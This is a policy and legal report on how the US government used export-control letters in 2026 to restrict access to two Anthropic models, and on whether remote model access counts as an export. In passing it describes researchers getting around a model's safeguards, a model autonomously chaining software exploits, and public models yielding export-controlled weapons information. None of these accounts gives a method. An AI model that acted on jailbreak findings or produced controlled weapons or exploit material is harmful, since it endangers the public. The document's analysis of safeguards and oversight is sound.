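# US export licensing and pre-release review of frontier AI models, and what changing rules mean for allies

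## How access to an AI model can be controlled, and what the United States did before June 2026

Export control laws let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, and who abroad may have them. In 2026 the United States applied these laws to particular commercial AI models for the first time, to decide which foreigners could use them. In the same months, the government moved toward examining new models before their release. Both practices concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their day. The strongest come from a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and people and firms worldwide use them.

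The rules changed quickly, and some changes undid earlier ones. Critics argue that this loses the United States the trust of its allies, pushes those allies toward other suppliers and eventually hurts American laboratories. The opposing argument is that a government facing a new danger has to act fast and keep its discretion. Weighing these claims requires knowing how access to a model can be controlled and what Washington had already tried.

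### Weights and remote access

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to input. If a bank in Lisbon, for example, has a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers, it can keep running and adapting the model in its own building whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that developers who publish their weights can no longer see what users do with the model and cannot take the weights back.

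The bank can also buy remote access, which leaves the weights with the provider. The bank sends text over the internet to the provider's computers, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receives the answer. The provider can refuse a request, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to do any of these. Remote access therefore allows much finer control than transferring the weights, but it also makes the customer more vulnerable to losing access.

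Most foreign users of frontier models are in the exposed position. The leading American developers sell their best models as closed-weight models, keeping the weights to themselves. RAND (2026), an American research institute, compared visits to the websites of the major US and Chinese language models and found that the American ones dominated worldwide, though the Chinese ones had gained ground in some regions. Website visits are a rough gauge because they miss companies that reach a model through an API and anyone who privately runs a downloaded open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights).

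### Export control for ordinary goods

American export controls developed around machines, materials and blueprints. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, describes the chain of authority in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President to regulate exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and directs the President to act mainly through the Commerce Department. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It keeps the Commerce Control List, a list of controlled items in which each entry has a classification number.

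A precision machine tool, for example, can cut parts for both cars and missiles. Its maker finds the tool on the list, then checks where it is going, who will use it and for what. Some sales need no permission. Others fall under a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. For the rest, the maker must apply for an export licence, and BIS reviews the application under a stated policy that can favour approval or denial.

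The obligation still applies after the tool leaves the country. If a German buyer resells it to a firm in Turkey, that sale is a reexport and may need an American licence even though no American takes part. A sale to another firm inside Germany is an in-country transfer, which may also need a licence. Foreign direct product rules extend American control to some goods that foreigners make abroad with American technology or equipment.

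Sharing knowledge can also count as an export. An engineer who emails controlled blueprints to a colleague in Seoul has exported them. If the engineer instead shows them to a colleague in Ohio who is a Korean citizen, the law treats the disclosure as an export to Korea. This is called a deemed export, and it matters to any AI laboratory that employs foreign researchers.

Software used over the internet fits the scheme badly. BIS had long treated sending code abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export. But in advisory opinions going back to 2009, BIS also said that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners remotely use software that it runs on an American server, provided they receive no code or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under this approach,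 sending weights to the bank in Lisbon would be an export, but selling it remote access would not. The Commerce Department departed from that reading in June 2026.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, no entry on the control list covered AI model weights. BIS created one on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, as part of a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and models known as the AI Diffusion Rule.

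The new entry, number 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. This number served as a stand-in for capability, which is harder to measure. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), exporting such weights to a broad set of countries would require authorisation. An exception allowed companies based in the United States and certain allied countries to deploy their weights abroad without seeking authorisation, but not in countries under a US arms embargo. The control also extended to some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology.

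The control did not cover open-weight models, or any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if the closed model's training had passed the threshold. There was little point in restricting a model when anyone could download a better one. The cutoff for closed models would therefore rise whenever someone published a stronger open model anywhere in the world.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes in plain terms:

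| Tier | Countries | Advanced AI chips | Closed weights above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 US allies, among them Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom | Almost no restriction | Companies based in the US or Tier 1 could store them in secure data centres |
| 2 | Most of the rest of the world | National caps, which a country or provider could get raised | Only companies based in the US or Tier 1 could store them, in secure data centres |
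| 3 | Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | No exports | No exports |

In Tier 2, BIS would presume in favour of a chip licence until the country had used up its allocation, and would refuse after that. A country could double its cap, up to 100,000 of the most advanced processors of the day, by reaching an agreement with Washington, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). NATO has 31 members besides the United States, and only 18 countries were on the favoured list, so some treaty allies faced caps. The dispute over how Washington ranks friendly countries in AI therefore began well before anyone restricted a particular model.

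Still, the Bureau of Industry and Security made some effort to keep the rule predictable. The preamble of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites the 2018 Act's demand that export rules be "transparent, predictable, and timely" as a reason for not requiring companies to comply until 15 May 2025. The same passage notes that the Act also calls for rules flexible enough to adapt. In the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials presented the chip allocations as a three-year roadmap but declined to fix the figures for future years because security needs and the industry were changing too fast.

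The rule lasted four months. In April 2025 seven Republican senators asked the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to withdraw it, arguing that it would drive countries toward cheap Chinese substitutes. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

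The announcement left unclear whether this was a repeal. Commerce published two versions, one stating that the department had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. The status of model weights was even less clear. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically addressed it. The department later told GAO that it had only begun the rescission process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

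The replacement was slow to appear. BIS sent a final rule entitled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). On 12 May 2026 GAO decided that the non-enforcement policy was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress, and that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned that a company ignoring the Diffusion Rule was relying on a press release, and that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. Pillsbury thought such a company could arguably defend itself by citing the press release, but advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule.

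The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the government announced the repeal, and states that the rule "has never been enforced." The new rule's own controls cover chips and data centres. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to obtain advanced American chips if they will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is American-owned. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed the entry for model weights, along with most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule.

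When the Commerce Department acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026, the United States had one published rule on the weights of frontier models, and its officials had instructions not to enforce it. The country had no published rule on remote access to such models.

### Testing by agreement

Government testing of models developed separately from export control and was voluntary. President Biden ordered frontier laboratories to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump rescinded that order within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). A set of voluntary agreements remained in effect.

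The responsible body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

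NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the testing works. A developer gives CAISI a model before public release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see capabilities the safeguards might hide. Specialists from other agencies may take part, some testing can take place in classified settings, and testing may continue after release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements". The government learned a good deal from the testing, but developers still decided when to release their models and to whom.

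### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Without human guidance, the model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary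 user take complete control of a machine. The maintainers of all three programs had patched these flaws by the time of the announcement.

A model that finds such flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so Anthropic gave defenders access first. Project Glasswing gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. All eleven launch partners are American. Anthropic chose them itself, though it was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

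Within a month the administration was reconsidering its hands-off policy. In early May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was weighing a review that would let the National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director see new models before release. Loesel, who opposes the idea as the beginning of a licensing system, attributes it to Mythos. The timing and the model's demonstrated abilities support that explanation. In the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS listed powerful offensive cyber operations among the things that improving models would come to support, and fifteen months later Mythos had produced working exploits.

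Mythos also exposed the limits of the existing instruments. The partners used the model remotely, through Anthropic's API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a control on weights would not have applied to them, even if it had been enforced. A hostile user would have needed only an account. CAISI could test such a model, but testing did not determine who got accounts. Anthropic, a private company, decided that for Mythos Preview. Another developer with a similar model might have chosen differently, and Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers less committed to deploying them safely. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for government review of frontier models, and ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export control.

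## The order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary review. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public. If a user asked it for help with certain cybersecurity or biology tasks, classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each exchange) blocked the request, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of staff working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch and set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

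Fable 5 stayed online for a little over three days.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the security agencies had soured before Fable 5 launched. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces part of the mistrust to the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Press accounts named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any ties. The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it had first threatened export controls over this episode, but a source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked access without any threat. According to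 the *Washington Post*, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before the launch.

The order's immediate trigger was that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that it came up in a call about something else, and that Jassy told Bessent the cyber capabilities of other labs' models were also a concern. But *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback.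 Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies had also contacted officials by Friday morning.

Senior officials met that morning, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke with about half a dozen officials over three calls and argued that the flaw was narrow. He asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the model, and Bessent called this a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m.,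 and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for specified exports. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. A foreign person is an organisation incorporated outside the United States, or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It had no end date, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

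Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers behind the letter. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second, under the Export Administration Regulations, covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers dispute whether either power covers remote access.

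The order did not bar Americans in the United States from using either model. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, by its own estimate, and had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have cut off most users abroad, but not foreigners inside the United States, such as a Canadian engineer in Detroit. Business customers made the problem worse, because a bank that builds Fable 5 into its own software passes on requests from staff and clients whom Anthropic never deals with.

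With more time, Anthropic might have built a system for checking passports, but the order took effect immediately and a mistake could have led to prosecution. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for everyone to ensure compliance. Its other models stayed available. An order aimed at foreigners therefore also cut off American users, including the American companies that had just received Mythos 5 to repair their own software. It also took both models off the market, as officials had demanded that afternoon.

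### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had meanwhile signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The order also set off talks among the G7 governments about access to American models. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick asking for the factual basis of the order and the technical evaluations behind it. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), also asks whether unrestricted models had the same capability and who would decide when access could resume.

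Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials as the negotiations continued. Amodei kept his distance, and people familiar with the talks said this helped reduce friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Covering foreign employees mattered because an American power company, for example, had never needed a licence for its American staff, but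 had gone without Mythos 5 because a foreign colleague might use it.

The exemption was narrow. About 200 firms had been able to use Mythos earlier in the month, and no foreign organisation was on the new list. Fable 5 remained under the order of 12 June. Lutnick also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirement's scope if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners.

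Four days later, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, ending a licence requirement that had lasted eighteen days. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve its remaining Glasswing partners, American or foreign, but it was still coordinating with the government over their access.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments from Anthropic. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. The law firm notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed, but Anthropic published its own, more detailed version. Anthropic will give government evaluators early access to any new model that materially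 advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, and its staff will work beside the evaluators. The company will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), share the fixes for independent testing, and supply computing power for government research.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding. In June, Anthropic and the government had argued over how serious a flaw was without an agreed way to measure it. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities beyond those of existing tools, worked for many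 kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a real attack, or was easy to find.

Commerce kept the power to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic could therefore meet all its commitments and still lose its foreign customers again. Those customers had no part in the negotiations and gained no protection from the result.

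### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. That fear has some support. Mayer Brown called the order's worldwide scope unprecedented but accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the concern a factual basis. If the *Post*'s account of the NSA is right, some security officials wanted controls before they had heard of Amazon's finding. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) adds weaker evidence, from a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. It was unclear how officials had learned of the supposed access, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned it in their conversations about the order.

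Fear of foreign intelligence services does not by itself explain why the order covered every country. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products from within China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that Lutnick cited a provision about a defined set of countries to restrict all foreigners, and notes that his letter identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible. Two arguments could support the wider scope, though Lutnick made neither in the letter. First, a control limited to China and Russia would have been easy to evade, because a hostile service can open an account through a front company in a friendly country. Second, according to Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an administration official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened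 its own systems. That would justify a short pause for everybody.

Officials also blamed the company's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes one official on Anthropic's "recklessness". David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted reluctantly. Both sides say that officials asked for a withdrawal and that Amodei did not agree to one. But a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem, and 90 minutes is very little time to investigate a security report, let alone fix what it describes.

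The charge of recklessness is also hard to reconcile with what happened before the launch. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, according to a source close to the company, and had tested the safeguards with government help. The company says it received explicit approval to release Fable 5. It said publicly at launch that no safeguards were likely to be perfect. Officials who accepted that risk on Tuesday could reasonably change their minds on Friday only if Amazon had found something worse than Anthropic had led them to expect.

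Most of the public technical evidence suggests that it had not. Anthropic tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that these models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the safeguards used before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

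Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to go public at the time, or from people it showed the report to. A White House official said that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and that officials felt they had "proof", but the administration did not publish the analysis. A minor flaw could also be a warning of worse ones. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would open up a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, and a cautious official might have preferred to act before that happened. But the same reasoning would apply to any model with comparable abilities, so a government that used it to justify an order would need to explain when such a model could be safe enough to release.

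Some critics suspected that the administration's real aim was to punish Anthropic or gain leverage over it. The company had worked closely with the military. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) says the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon then sought terms allowing it to use the models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. The government had never applied that label to an American business. Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation for its views on AI safety, as OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration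 over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reported.

The case for a political motive is circumstantial. Lutnick restricted only Anthropic, although other companies' models could do what had alarmed officials. An administration official answered that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. Sacks had earlier called Anthropic "woke". After the shutdown, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if the company could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

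Other evidence suggests the order was not retaliation. Sacks and a White House official denied that it was connected to the Pentagon dispute. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to help the government punish it. The White House had been repairing relations with the company before June, and it soon asked OpenAI to restrict a release as well. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that even Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who called the order "simply cartoonish", could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

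No public document shows that officials used the order to win the Pentagon dispute. It seems more likely that they were genuinely alarmed, and that their existing distrust of the company made them less willing to wait for its explanation. The difference may not matter much to a foreign customer, because either way access to the model depended partly on how well one American company got on with a few officials.

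### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, answered questions about the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs on 14 July. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI.

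This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers thought highly of the original safeguards. CAISI may have formed that opinion only after the order, or it may have considered the underlying model dangerous however good the safeguards were. Kessler did not produce an assessment that would show which explanation is correct.

Kessler also testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. A request to supply Fable 5 to one hospital in Belgium would therefore have gone before more departments than the order that cut off every foreign user. Treasury and White House officials did join the calls on 12 June, but that is a much weaker check than a formal review, in which each department has to take a position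 on the evidence.

The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler presented the order as a step toward objective standards for the whole government and, when asked whether public rules for the industry would follow, said "I think that's going to happen". On 3 August, five senators were still asking the administration for its criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting restrictions on AI models, in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

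## Is it an export when a foreigner uses a model over the internet?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order of 12 June treated every foreign customer's use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 as an export. Those customers received answers to their questions but never the models' weights. If providing those answers is not an export, the laws Lutnick cited gave him no power to stop it, however dangerous the models were. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export control law because it targeted the mere use of a model.

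Lutnick's letter did not spell out the reasoning, but the order holds up only if four claims are true:

- A model is "technology" in the sense of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).
- Anthropic releases that technology when it lets a foreigner query the model.
- The risk that the model will reach foreign military intelligence justifies a licence requirement.
- That risk justifies the requirement for every country in the world.

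### Is a model "technology"?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. A turbine blade's blueprint qualifies because someone can make the blade from it. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter named no item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier. According to the firm, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

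The government's best reply is that a model is effectively its weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and the AI Diffusion Rule had already put them on the control list. A court could well accept this and read "model" in the letter as shorthand for the weights. But this reading helps the government only when someone receives the weights, and Anthropic's customers never do.

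Whether a model counts as technology or software also matters, because different rules apply to each inside the United States. According to the Harvard Law Review, a deemed export can involve technology or source code, the instructions programmers write, but not object code, the version a computer runs. If a court decided that Fable 5 was a finished program, Commerce could still control a copy sent to Canada but could not use the deemed-export rule to stop a Canadian in Detroit from receiving the same copy.

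The essay suggests another defence for Anthropic, which is that the EAR do not cover software that its maker has widely disseminated, and Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to the general public. This defence looks weak because no member of the public had a copy of Fable 5 to pass on, and the exclusion, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains, applies to material that the public may pass on without restriction. Anthropic would also have trouble reconciling this defence with the argument that its customers never received any software.

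### Does answering a question release the model?

The government's argument is weakest here, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had spent years telling companies the opposite. In an advisory opinion on companies that rent out computing power over the internet, BIS (2009) concluded that such a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The service therefore fell outside the EAR, and the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. A provider would export something only if it also sent the customer controlled software or controlled technical material, such as a manual.

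In a 2011 opinion, BIS advised that a cloud company needed no deemed-export licence for the foreign IT administrators it employed to run its systems. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that BIS generally held the cloud user responsible for compliance, but limited its advice to the facts of the request.

The third opinion comes closest to a chat with an AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considered customers who use a finished application on an American server without downloading it. A foreign user sends data to the server, which processes it and returns the result. BIS found no export of software in this. It applied the same reasoning to restricted encryption software, so some foreign governments that would have needed a licence to download the software could use it on an American server without one. DeButts (2014)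 thought the opinion completed the guidance on how companies could legally serve customers abroad. The industry relied on all three opinions, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

BIS took a similar position in a 2016 rule on what counts as a release. BIS explained, in a passage quoted by the Harvard Law Review, that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 customer does not see the model's weights, source code, or architecture.

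Commerce could answer that a customer can extract the model's abilities without seeing any of these. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. But the possibility of copying something has not been enough before. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. Distillation also takes far more queries than an ordinary customer ever sends, so it would better justify limits on bulk use than a ban on a single question.

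A stronger reply is that the model's answers may themselves be exports. The 2014 opinion includes the reservation that "there may be export of technology in this context". If a model gives a user abroad working instructions for building a controlled item, the provider has sent technology abroad in the ordinary sense, even though a machine wrote the text. The Law Reform Institute tested whether publicly available models from four leading American developers could do this. According to Just Security, every model, without jailbreaks, produced information in at least one weapons category that an expert judged likely to be subject to arms export controls. The testers did not build anything to check that the information was accurate.

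The facts have also changed since 2009. The companies in that opinion could not see what their customers were running, and BIS reasoned that a customer who exported the results was responsible for them. When a customer queries Fable 5, Anthropic's system writes the answer. Just Security argues that the developer is therefore the exporter, even if a user tricks the model into producing controlled material. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might create different obligations, so the old opinions do not settle how the law treats an answer that contains controlled technology.

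This reply still does not support Lutnick's order. It would justify controlling particular answers, such as exploit code for certain systems, but Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, whatever the customer asked. A Parisian who wants help with a cover letter receives no controlled technology, and answers that a model has not yet written are at most the "potential access" that BIS had said was not a release. To cover every query, the government has to argue that it cannot trust the safeguards to separate harmless answers from dangerous ones. Rozenshtein likewise concludes that a blanket ban needs a preventive justification, which depends on whether Anthropic's filters work, which the two sides disputed.

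### The military-intelligence power

One of the two powers Lutnick cited is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Under it, BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence end use or end user of certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a group that includes Iran and North Korea. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) explains that the bureau adopted rules on military intelligence to carry out the 2018 Act's instruction to control dealings with foreign military intelligence services.

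An end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A different section covers civilian intelligence agencies. An end use is work such as developing, operating or repairing weapons and other military items in support of one of these organisations.

The power suits an urgent case. It applies to items that are not on the control list, so the uncertain status of the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights did not matter. BIS can use it by private notice, and has to find only a risk, not prove that a diversion has happened. Lutnick did not name a military-intelligence end use, which Harvard Law Review criticised, but that may not invalidate his use of the power, because a risk that the GRU would get the model is enough under the text, whatever the GRU meant to do with it.

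The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, asked about the evidence behind the finding in a list of twelve questions, which Liccardo's office published. Among other things, they asked who had taken part in the technical evaluation, what Commerce would require before it granted a licence or lifted the control, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first. They requested answers by 26 June.

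A court might have asked for less than the four members did. In an earlier case about the 2018 Act, companies challenged Commerce's power to restrict exports to foreign entities that violate human rights. Katsas, the appeals judge who wrote the opinion, summarised their argument as a claim that the restrictions broke "clear and mandatory legal limits". Anthropic's customers would probably have had to make a similar claim. Such a claim is easier to make about the meaning of "export" than about how much risk is acceptable, because judges interpret statutes every day but rarely see the intelligence behind a security decision.

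### Every country in the world

Section 744.22(b) can apply even when the buyer is outside Russia and China. The GRU counts as an end user "wherever located", and the word "diversion" covers a sale to a harmless-looking company in Vienna that intends to pass the item on. The government could therefore require a licence for some exports to friendly countries.

But the section refers to "specific exports", and Lutnick's order covered every export of two models to every foreigner. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce normally uses letters of this kind to require American makers of chips or chipmaking equipment to get a licence for exports to particular customers in China.

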